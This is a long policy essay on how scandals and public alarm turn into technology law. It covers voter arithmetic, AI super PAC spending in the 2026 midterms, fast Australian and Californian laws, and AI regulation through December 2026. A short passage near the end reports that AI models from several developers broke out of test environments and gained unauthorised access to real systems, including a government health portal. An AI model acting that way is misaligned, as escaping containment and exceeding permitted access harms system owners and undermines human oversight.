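Voters also need to know whom to blame. A bill that dies in committee usually gets no recorded vote, and a member can truthfully tell voters that it never reached the floor. Blame is easier to assign when the parties take clearly different positions, but in an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, though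 some may have been expressing general disapproval of Trump.

Even voters who know whom to blame may be too few to change the result. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House district, 1 percent of them (3,000) consider AI the country's most important problem, and half of those already planned to vote against the member who is blocking a bill. If a third of the other 1,500 switch to the opponent, the member loses 500 votes and the opponent gains 500. That shifts the margin by 1,000 votes, or a third of a percentage point, and few House races are that close.

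### What news of a scandal does to opinion

Pepper Culpepper's theory of quiet politics holds that business loses influence when the public pays attention. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested how news of a scandal affects what voters want. They surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States early in 2020. About 17,500 of them returned for an experiment in which each read one randomly assigned news article.

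The control group read about an ordinary company, such as the retailer Office Depot in the United States. Other groups read about a real scandal at a big bank in their country, which for Americans was Wells Fargo's treatment of its customers. Each scandal story had five versions. One gave only the details, one added comments from a left-wing party, one added comments from a right-wing party, one blamed cosy relations between banks and government, and one followed a victim. Everyone then responded to six statements, for example that executives who take excessive risks should face jail. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning stricter regulation.

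All five versions raised support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points, a small change but one produced by a single article. A rise of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving up a whole point while nobody else moved. The increases equal 13 to 17 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of a scandal story wanted stricter rules than about 56 percent of the control group did, compared with 50 percent if the story had no effect.

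Culpepper and colleagues repeated the experiment that autumn with different banks, using only the version about cosy relations with government. The effect was 0.06, about half as large. Results for individual countries were less consistent. The effect was statistically significant in four of the six countries the first time and three the second, but only in Australia and France both times. In Switzerland, where people trust big banks more, it was not significant either time.

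Party made little difference. The stories with party comments worked about as well as the others. *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, by Culpepper and Lee, analysed an earlier Australian survey and found no significant relationship between the party people identified with and their views on financial regulation. Views on AI may also depend little on party for now, which would make it easier for news to move voters on both sides.

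These experiments measured readers' agreement immediately after they read an article. Nobody asked whether they now ranked banking among the country's main problems or would vote differently because of the article. The articles worked partly by making people angry, according to the project's report on CORDIS, the European Union's research database. That anger may be more relevant to voting than the small shift in readers' opinions.

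Scandals have led senators to abandon a filibuster, which a difference of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale can hardly explain. Republicans stopped blocking the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, after a Senate hearing exposed conflicts of interest at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Culpepper and Lee argue in *The Art of the Shitty Deal* that the hearing gave reporters a clear story and made Goldman and its chief executive the face of the whole industry. According to a Prospect review of their 2026 book, *Billionaire Backlash*, the financial crisis alone had not been enough. They argue in the book that people hold latent opinions about big companies, which a scandal can turn into outrage. For a while, legislators are then too embarrassed to side with lobbyists.

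If so, a scandal mainly changes an issue's priority. Most people already distrusted banks in 2010, and the hearing made it risky for a senator to be seen defending one. But Dodd-Frank passed, so the argument still needs to be checked against scandals that caused just as much anger and led to no law.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily. They spent through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

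Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that one of its aims was to punish lawmakers who push state rules on AI. Public First wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the AI company Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

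The table shows some of the races in which they spent most or took opposite sides. It draws on figures from Stan and from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) by Molly White, a writer who tracks the technology industry's campaign spending.

| Race | Industry-funded spending | Safety-funded spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores came second |
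| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None reported | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | None reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd District | None reported | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |

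The New York primary was the closest test of whether supporting AI regulation loses a politician votes. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on large AI developers, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost, but Public First had spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who cared about the issue therefore had two acceptable candidates, so the result does not show whether Bores's law hurt or helped him. Other state legislators may still have noticed that writing such a law can bring $8 million of hostile advertising.

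The Senate race in South Carolina is the best evidence of harm in the other direction. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", after the large computer facilities that AI companies need and many residents do not want nearby. Andrews won in a strongly Republican state, but it was a very good year for Democrats, who took both chambers of Congress. White listed twelve competitive races where AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money on one side and the winner was known by the next morning. Democrats won eleven of them. The industry's side lost nine, each time backing a Republican. Many of those Republicans would probably have lost without the money, so the tally is weak evidence that AI cost them votes. A better test would compare candidates who received AI money with similar candidates in similar districts who did not.

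Win counts can also make donors look more effective than they are. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC and the model for the AI networks, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spending a little on sure winners raises a donor's success rate and earns the winners' goodwill.

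Leading the Future also mostly chose safe seats in the general election. Late in October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had already spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million in the Bores race (Stan's later figures are slightly higher). Observers told Sledge that the networks held back because they had realised how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But a network that wanted allies in Congress at little risk would also have chosen safe seats.

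### Voting on data centres

Voters' views were much clearer when they voted directly on AI infrastructure. On midterm election day, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a Gallup report by Jones (2026), had already found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48 percent strongly opposed one.

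A ballot measure removes most of the obstacles to turning public opinion into law. People can vote against a data centre without abandoning their party, and no committee chair can stop the measure once it is on the ballot. Italians similarly rejected nuclear power in a 2011 referendum.

The subject also helped, because a data centre is a building in a particular place and its neighbours can picture living beside it. The votes do not show that people would choose a member of Congress for supporting safety tests on AI models. They may even have drawn attention away from such tests, because a candidate can promise to block a local data centre without taking a view on how companies should train their systems. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win, but says much less about other worries over AI.

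### Votes that politicians fear to lose

Sceptics can explain most of this by arguing that few voters choose a candidate because of technology policy, so a legislator who ignores AI risks almost nothing. The Gallup figures support this view, as does the lack of an election clearly decided by AI regulation.

The reply is that politicians worry about future elections as well as current polls. A member of Congress who blocks a bill today may have to defend that decision after a disaster, when many more people care. Priorities can change quickly. Gallup found that 25 percent of Americans named an economic issue as the country's most important problem in September 2007, and 86 percent did in February 2009. If 10 percent of voters in the invented district put AI first instead of 1 percent, the same arithmetic would change the margin by more than three points, enough to decide a competitive seat.

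Angela Merkel's reversal on nuclear power fits this reply, since her government changed its policy before disappointed supporters had much chance to leave. Such cases are awkward as evidence, because when a politician avoids losing votes there is no loss to measure.

Fear of losing elections can also stop a law. White argues that much of Fairshake's influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its money, whether or not that money decides elections. Fairshake claimed credit when Sherrod Brown, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, but he won. If White is right, the industry's defeat will make legislators less afraid to regulate cryptocurrency, and perhaps AI, even if few Ohioans were thinking of either when they voted.

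Members of the next Congress are already acting as though the issue could matter to them. Newsweek reported that in the weeks after the election, three House members from both parties moved to start a caucus on AI safety, and several senators called for pauses or new oversight. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, doubted that these efforts would lead to strict laws, arguing that technology companies help write the rules and fund the politicians: "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it."

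The bills now before Congress offer a way to compare the two views. If members act because they fear losing votes later, some of them could pass while only about 1 percent of Americans name technology as the main problem. If the sceptics are right, the bills will probably stall until that figure rises sharply or an influential interest group wants one passed.

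## The legislative record on digital technology, from data scandals to deepfakes

Australia's Parliament passed internet laws in 2019 and 2024, each within days of receiving the text and no more than a few months before a federal election. The US Congress has faced similar alarm about privacy, encryption and children's safety online, and most of its bills on these subjects have failed. But California passed a broad privacy law in one week in 2018, and Congress passed a law on intimate deepfakes in 2025, so American institutions do not always prevent quick action. The quick laws may have been easier to pass because they were narrow, had a clear victim, or faced a deadline that made inaction risky.

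### Two quick Australian laws

On 15 March 2019 an Australian gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. On 3 April the Australian government introduced a Senate bill on violent videos, and senators passed it the same day. The House of Representatives passed it on 4 April, and it became law on 5 April, 21 days after the attack. The Parliament of Australia's official record, *Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Bill 2019* (2019), shows that nobody circulated an amendment.

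Senators voted on the bill before the government had published its text, according to iTnews' *Govt expands socmed crackdown laws, including jail time* (2019). They passed 19 bills in 45 minutes that night, and one senator interrupted to ask where the text of this one was. The opposition Labor party voted for the bill, although its legal spokesman had "serious concerns" that it was "poorly drafted", BuzzFeed reported.

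The Act made it a crime for websites and hosting companies to leave up recordings of terrorism, murder, torture, rape or kidnapping made by the attackers or their accomplices. A company that does not remove them "expeditiously", a term the Act does not define, can be fined up to 10 percent of its annual turnover.

Both main parties had a reason to hurry. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2019) complained that the government had introduced the bill just in time for the election announcement. Parliament did not sit again before the election, so a delayed bill would have lapsed. Labor could have insisted on an inquiry, but it would then have campaigned as the party that held up a law against videos of massacres. The government apparently had no such bill before the attack, which suggests that officials can draft a narrow statute from scratch while public attention lasts.

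Australia's 2024 law barring children under 16 from holding social media accounts followed months of worry about teenagers' mental health rather than a single event. The idea came from South Australia, whose government had proposed a ban for children under 14 and parental consent for those aged 14 and 15, according to the *Dissenting Report from Senator the Hon Matt Canavan* (2024). The national bill gave parents no role.

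The government introduced the bill on Thursday 21 November. A Senate committee took submissions until the next day, held one hearing on Monday and reported on Tuesday (Parliament of Australia, 2024). It asked people to keep submissions to one or two pages. Canavan says that about 15,000 arrived and that the committee had published only 91 when he wrote. The committee did not hear from the eSafety Commissioner, the official who would write the guidelines on checking ages, and the government's trial of age-checking technology still had months to run. The campaign group Digital Rights Watch called the inquiry a "sham consultation" in its *Submission* (2024).

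The House passed the bill by 101 votes to 13 on 27 November, and the Senate passed an amended version by 34 to 19 the next day. The House accepted the amendments on 29 November, and the bill became law on 10 December.

The government largely chose this deadline itself. The last sitting week of the year was ending and an election was due by May, but Parliament could have returned to the bill in February. Canavan pointed out that the ban would not take effect for 12 months, so senators could have spent some of that time on scrutiny without delaying it.

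The same committee recommended a "digital duty of care", a general obligation on platforms to protect their users. Parliament passed the age limit that week but left the broader duty for later, although the same government backed both in response to the same alarm.

### Children's online safety in Congress

In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed the company's internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. In February 2022 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a duty of care to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders did not bring it to a vote.

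The House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that House leaders used the fast procedure for bills with wide support. That procedure requires a two-thirds majority, which the bill cleared by 11 votes. The bill would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms, a requirement Blackburn and Blumenthal consider too weak. Blumenthal had already called the bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

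The two chambers also disagreed about state laws until House negotiators agreed to let states exceed the federal standard. Free speech groups object to both approaches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that platforms would check everyone's age to avoid liability for harm to teenagers.

On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). A month later a House subcommittee replaced a proposed social media ban for children with a rule on consent to data use (Roll Call, 2026, *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate*). By mid-November senators hoped to add online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

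Nearly everyone in Congress therefore supports some law on children's safety, just as nearly everyone supported a ban on cloning babies. The disagreement comes from what each party wants from platforms. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that both parties want to change Section 230, the legal shield for platforms from the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Democrats mostly want companies to remove more harmful material, while many Republicans think they already remove too much.

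### One data scandal, two American responses

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. California passed a privacy law 103 days later, while Congress had still not passed one by late 2026.

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had started work on a Californian privacy law before the scandal. He spent more than $3 million collecting signatures to put a privacy measure on the November 2018 ballot. According to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*, the legislature had let a privacy bill stall in 2017 under pressure from technology companies. Senators moved the bill, AB 375, to the inactive file that September and took it out again on 21 June 2018, as LegiScan's *CA AB375* shows.

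A 2014 state law let sponsors withdraw a measure that had already qualified for the ballot, until a set date. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his if the legislature passed an acceptable substitute by 28 June. That day the Senate passed AB 375 by 36 votes to 0 and the Assembly passed it by 73 to 0. Under its normal rules the Assembly could not have voted until 30 June, so members first voted 54 to 22 to suspend those rules. At least some of the 22 objected to the haste, but none voted against the bill. Governor Jerry Brown signed it that afternoon.

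The companies disliked AB 375 but feared the ballot measure more. The measure would have let people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2018), while AB 375 allowed lawsuits only over certain data breaches. A campaign against the measure could have cost more than $100 million, as The Intercept's *Google and Facebook Are Quietly Fighting California’s Privacy Rights Initiative, Emails Reveal* (2018) reported, and large donors would have had to be named in the advertisements. If voters had approved the measure, the legislature would have needed a two-thirds vote in both houses to change it. The Internet Association, a lobbying group, said it would not block AB 375, because the bill prevented an "even worse" law (Fox and Hounds Daily, *Major Online Privacy Bill Becomes Law After Whirlwind Week*, 2018).

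The Cambridge Analytica scandal probably made the threat more credible. Facebook gave $200,000 to the campaign against the measure in February 2018, and in April, after the scandal, it promised to give no more. But in June its lobbyist joined conference calls about weakening the proposal.

Outsiders saw a week of frantic lawmaking. Eric Goldman, a law professor who opposed the bill, contrasted those seven days with the four years Europe had spent on its data protection regulation (MediaPost, *Tech Companies Won't Fight California Privacy Proposal*). Senator Robert Hertzberg, who negotiated the deal, told IAPP that he and others had been exchanging drafts for months. Both descriptions may be accurate, since negotiators can prepare a text in private without giving the public or other legislators a chance to examine it. The American Civil Liberties Union in California called the result "hastily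 drafted" (IAPP (2018)).

Mary Stone Ross, who had drafted much of the ballot measure, opposed withdrawing it but lost to Mactaggart and a third sponsor. She thought AB 375 defined the sale of data too narrowly and would leave out much of the sharing between companies. She also worried that privacy advocates had given up their "hammer", because legislators could now weaken the law without facing a vote on the stricter ballot measure.

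Congress responded to the same scandal by holding hearings with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in April 2018, but no stricter law would have taken effect if it did not legislate. In July 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill never reached the floor, partly because it would have overridden much of California's quickly passed law, which the state's politicians wanted to protect.

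The latest Republican proposal, the SECURE Data Act, had a subcommittee hearing on 3 June 2026. Supporters presented it as an alternative to European regulation, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). They also said it was hard for companies to comply with the different laws of 22 states, while critics said the bill would replace stronger state laws with a weaker standard (IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026)). The same kind of dispute had blocked an oil spill law for fourteen years. Members of Congress had introduced 49 privacy bills by September 2026, according to *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy compliance services. Having bills ready did not help, because none settled the dispute over state law.

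### Snowden and the European regulation

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed what became the General Data Protection Regulation in January 2012. It would give people rights over their data and allow regulators to fine companies a share of their worldwide turnover. Members of the European Parliament submitted almost 4,000 amendments, some of them copied from lobbyists' papers.

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, that showed American intelligence agencies were collecting data from large internet companies. That October a committee of the European Parliament approved a stricter version of the Commission's data protection proposal. It raised the maximum fine from 2 percent of turnover to 5 percent and limited when companies could give Europeans' data to foreign courts and governments.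 The Commission had dropped a similar limit from an early draft after American officials lobbied against it. The full Parliament approved the stricter version by 621 votes to 10 in March 2014.

National governments were slower and did not agree on a common position until June 2015. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016, 34 months after the first Snowden stories and more than four years after the proposal. The final text set the maximum fine at 4 percent and kept a milder version of the restriction on foreign requests.

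The disclosures strengthened a proposal already under negotiation, much as the elixir deaths led Congress to add a rule on new drugs to an existing bill, but they do not seem to have made the governments act much faster. Spying by a foreign intelligence agency is a different problem from the commercial use of data, and EU law leaves national security to member states. Campaigners used alarm about surveillance to strengthen rules that mostly bind private companies.

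### Encryption after San Bernardino

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI could not unlock an iPhone that one of them had used, and in February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help. Apple refused, arguing that such a tool would endanger all its customers.

In April, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein published a draft bill requiring companies to provide readable data whenever a court ordered it. The FBI had already dropped its case against Apple because it had paid an outside firm for a way into the phone, which removed the most visible reason for a law. Technology companies and security experts opposed the draft almost unanimously. They could point to people who would be exposed to criminals by weaker encryption, so both sides had potential victims to cite. The senators never formally introduced the bill.

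Congress has passed no such requirement since. The dispute returned in June 2026, when House negotiators deleted a clause from the KIDS Act stating that the bill did not require companies to weaken encryption.

Australia did pass a law on encrypted messages, on Parliament's last sitting day of 2018. It lets police and intelligence agencies order companies to help them read messages, but not to build in a "systemic weakness". Labor wanted more safeguards but withdrew its amendments at the last minute so that the agencies would have the powers over Christmas. A holiday deadline would have put little pressure on Burr and Feinstein's opponents, who would have won by waiting.

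### Intimate deepfakes

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Nearly every state already had a law on such images, and 30 explicitly covered sexual deepfakes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Klobuchar Bill to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*. In 2022 Congress had given victims the right to sue, but getting an image taken down remained difficult.

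Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024. Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate used an AI app to make fake pornographic images of her, was among the victims who campaigned for it. The Senate passed the bill unanimously that year, but House Republican leaders did not bring it to the floor, according to Deseret News (2025). Axios (2025) reported that Elon Musk helped to defeat it at the last minute. The bill was then part of a large spending package, which Musk attacked for reasons unrelated to the bill.

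Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the Take It Down Act on 16 January 2025. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 February without a new committee vote, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. In March Melania Trump, the first lady, met victims and their relatives at the Capitol. Oremus, writing in the *Washington Post*, thought the meeting galvanised Republican support. A House committee voted down several Democratic amendments, and on 28 April the House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2 after 40 minutes of debate. President Trump signed it on 19 May, 11 months after it was first introduced and 123 days after it was reintroduced.

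Meta, Google and Snap supported the bill, and Oremus contrasts this support with earlier attempts to regulate social media. Some digital rights groups opposed it or asked for changes. Lia Holland of Fight for the Future predicted that people would use takedown requests to remove lawful material they disliked, and others feared that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the Act selectively.

Australia created a deepfake offence in 2024 through a government bill that passed less than three months after it was introduced. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* reports penalties of up to six years in prison for sharing sexual deepfakes, or seven if the offender also made them.

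In early January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images and post them publicly. Most of the first official responses did not require a new law. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. British ministers announced that they would bring into force a 2025 provision that made creating such images an offence. X restricted Grok's image tools within about two weeks.

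On 13 January 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate had passed an earlier version in July 2024, after fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, but the House had not voted on it. The Grok scandal therefore returned the bill to the stage it had reached eighteen months earlier. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours under the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed before the scandal.

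### Narrowness, victims and deadlines

The table applies the three explanations to eight well-known cases, a deliberate mix of successes and failures.

| | Narrow statute | Clear victim | Deadline that made inaction costly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent videos, Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes, an election | Law 21 days after the attack |
| Minimum age, Australia | In form, but with a wide reach | Partly; teenagers in general | Partly; the government chose it | Law 19 days after introduction |
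| Privacy, California | No | No | Yes, a ballot measure | Law 103 days after the scandal |
| Intimate deepfakes, US | Yes | Yes | No | Law 11 months after the first bill |
| Data protection, EU | No | No | No | Law 34 months after the first disclosures |
| Privacy, Congress | No | No | No | No law after more than eight years |
| Encryption, Congress | In form, but with a wide reach | Yes, on both sides | No | No law after almost eleven years |
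| Children's safety, Congress | No | Yes | No | No law by mid-November 2026, more than four years after the first bill |

Having a clear victim explains the least about whether a law passes quickly. Parents of children who died after online harm have campaigned for years, and in February 2026 an installation in Los Angeles displayed pictures of 50 of these children on giant smartphones. Congress had still not passed a children's safety law that autumn. California legislated after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, even though few people could name anyone the company had injured. Victims probably do more to discourage open opposition, since hardly any member will vote against a bill to help a teenager whose classmate made fake pornography of her. Members can still disagree about the remedy or leave the bill off the agenda.

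Narrowness better fits the record of which laws passed. Australia passed an age limit and postponed a general duty of care, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act but no general rules for platforms. But a short rule can still demand a lot from many people. Burr and Feinstein's draft required only that data be readable, which would have changed the security of everyone's phones and messages. Australia's age limit, as written, reached far beyond Facebook and Instagram. Canavan complained that its definition could cover the exercise app Strava and newspaper comment sections. Parliament could pass it in a week partly because it left ministers to decide later which services to exempt.

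The Take It Down Act failed in 2024 but passed in 2025 because the president and the first lady wanted it, which gave House Republican leaders a reason to schedule a vote. Large technology companies also supported it, so few members had a reason to resist. The victims and the bill's narrow scope can't explain the change, because they were essentially the same in both years.

A deadline best explains California's law, which was broad and had no obvious victim behind it. The effect of a deadline depends on who loses when it passes. In California, companies that refused a deal risked a stricter ballot measure. In Australia in 2019, both main parties would have gone into an election without a law. In Congress, pending bills will die on 3 January 2027, which benefits those who want no law.

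This is why senators turned to the defence bill. Congress passes one every year, so opponents of an online safety provision would have to hold up military policy to stop it. But negotiators can quietly remove the provision, as they did with the oil spill rules in the 1980 Superfund bill. A large package can also collapse for unrelated reasons, as the spending bill that included the Take It Down Act did in December 2024.

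## AI from 2022 to December 2026

Several of the bills that will die on 3 January 2027 concern the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The European Union and three American states already had laws on such systems when a wave of alarm reached Congress in September 2026. Congress also had bills, some with sponsors from both parties, but had passed none of them by early December.

### ChatGPT and the European Union

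The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The proposal regulated AI by its use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones such as sorting job applications, and set few for the rest. But a general-purpose model, which can write essays or computer programs or answer medical questions, has no single use, so the proposal hardly affected the companies that made such models. National governments agreed on a common position six days after ChatGPT appeared and left the Commission to settle most of the rules for general-purpose models later.

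In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No government ordered a pause, but in June the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models to its version of the AI Act.

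Some governments tried to remove these duties. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France and Germany each had a young company that hoped to compete with OpenAI. In December negotiators agreed on two levels of duty. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document how the model works. Regulators presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

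The Act became law on 13 June 2024, 561 days after ChatGPT appeared. That was slower than the American oil spill law of 1990 but much faster than the EU's data protection regulation. Negotiators also had a deadline, because Europeans elected a new Parliament that June. Most of the Act has little to do with ChatGPT. The alarm led lawmakers to add rules on general-purpose models to a bill that was already moving, just as the elixir deaths led Congress to add rules on new drugs to a pending bill in 1938.

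The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery to as late as August 2028. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Officials had been working on the high-risk requirements since before 2021, but this long preparation did not ensure that anyone could apply them on time.

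### California's veto and second attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over disasters such as an attack with mass casualties. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Anthropic won some amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

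California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of academics to advise the state.

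Their report, published in June 2025, recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that an early law may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A state can reduce both risks by making companies disclose how they manage risks and letting officials check what they disclose, so that later laws rest on better evidence. The paper is not neutral about the approach, since one of its authors co-led the California report and now works at Anthropic. But its argument is close to the case Casper and colleagues make for process rules.

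Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed the advice. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. The bill left out the first bill's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and new liability for disasters. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

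No disaster prompted the law. Wiener acted like Kingdon's policy entrepreneur, bringing back a proposal after removing the parts that people with a veto would not accept. Because of the veto, California got its law a year later and without the audits. The audits would have begun in 2026, when several developers' models got out of their test environments. Nobody can tell whether an auditor would have noticed that those environments had a route to the internet.

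### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had passed SB 53. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite much of it to resemble SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

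Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028. California had dropped an audit requirement in order to get any law passed. Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws, but for New York this is true only of the final text, because its legislature voted before California's did.

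Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states, and none of the three has a filibuster like the US Senate's. The governor was the most important remaining veto point. Newsom and Hochul both used a veto or the threat of one to get a milder law, and once they were satisfied, nobody else could stop it. States also did not have to decide whether their laws would override anyone else's, a question that has divided Congress on oil spills, privacy and now AI.

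State AI laws made the question of federal rules more urgent in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A company that must comply with the laws of several states has more reason to want a single federal rule, as American carmakers did in the 1960s, but only if that rule overrides the state laws.

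### Break-ins and bills, May to August 2026

The Trump administration had favoured rapid development with few restrictions, but it began to change course before the public did. In May it agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model, Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Taking part remained voluntary, and in August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for the assessments, according to Forlini (2026).

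During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both paused some of their testing. Meta disclosed its own incident in August. Anthropic eventually reported four cases, and OpenAI admitted that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had breached an Australian government health portal.

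Members of Congress had already been drafting bills. In early June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four other original cosponsors. It would require published risk frameworks, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

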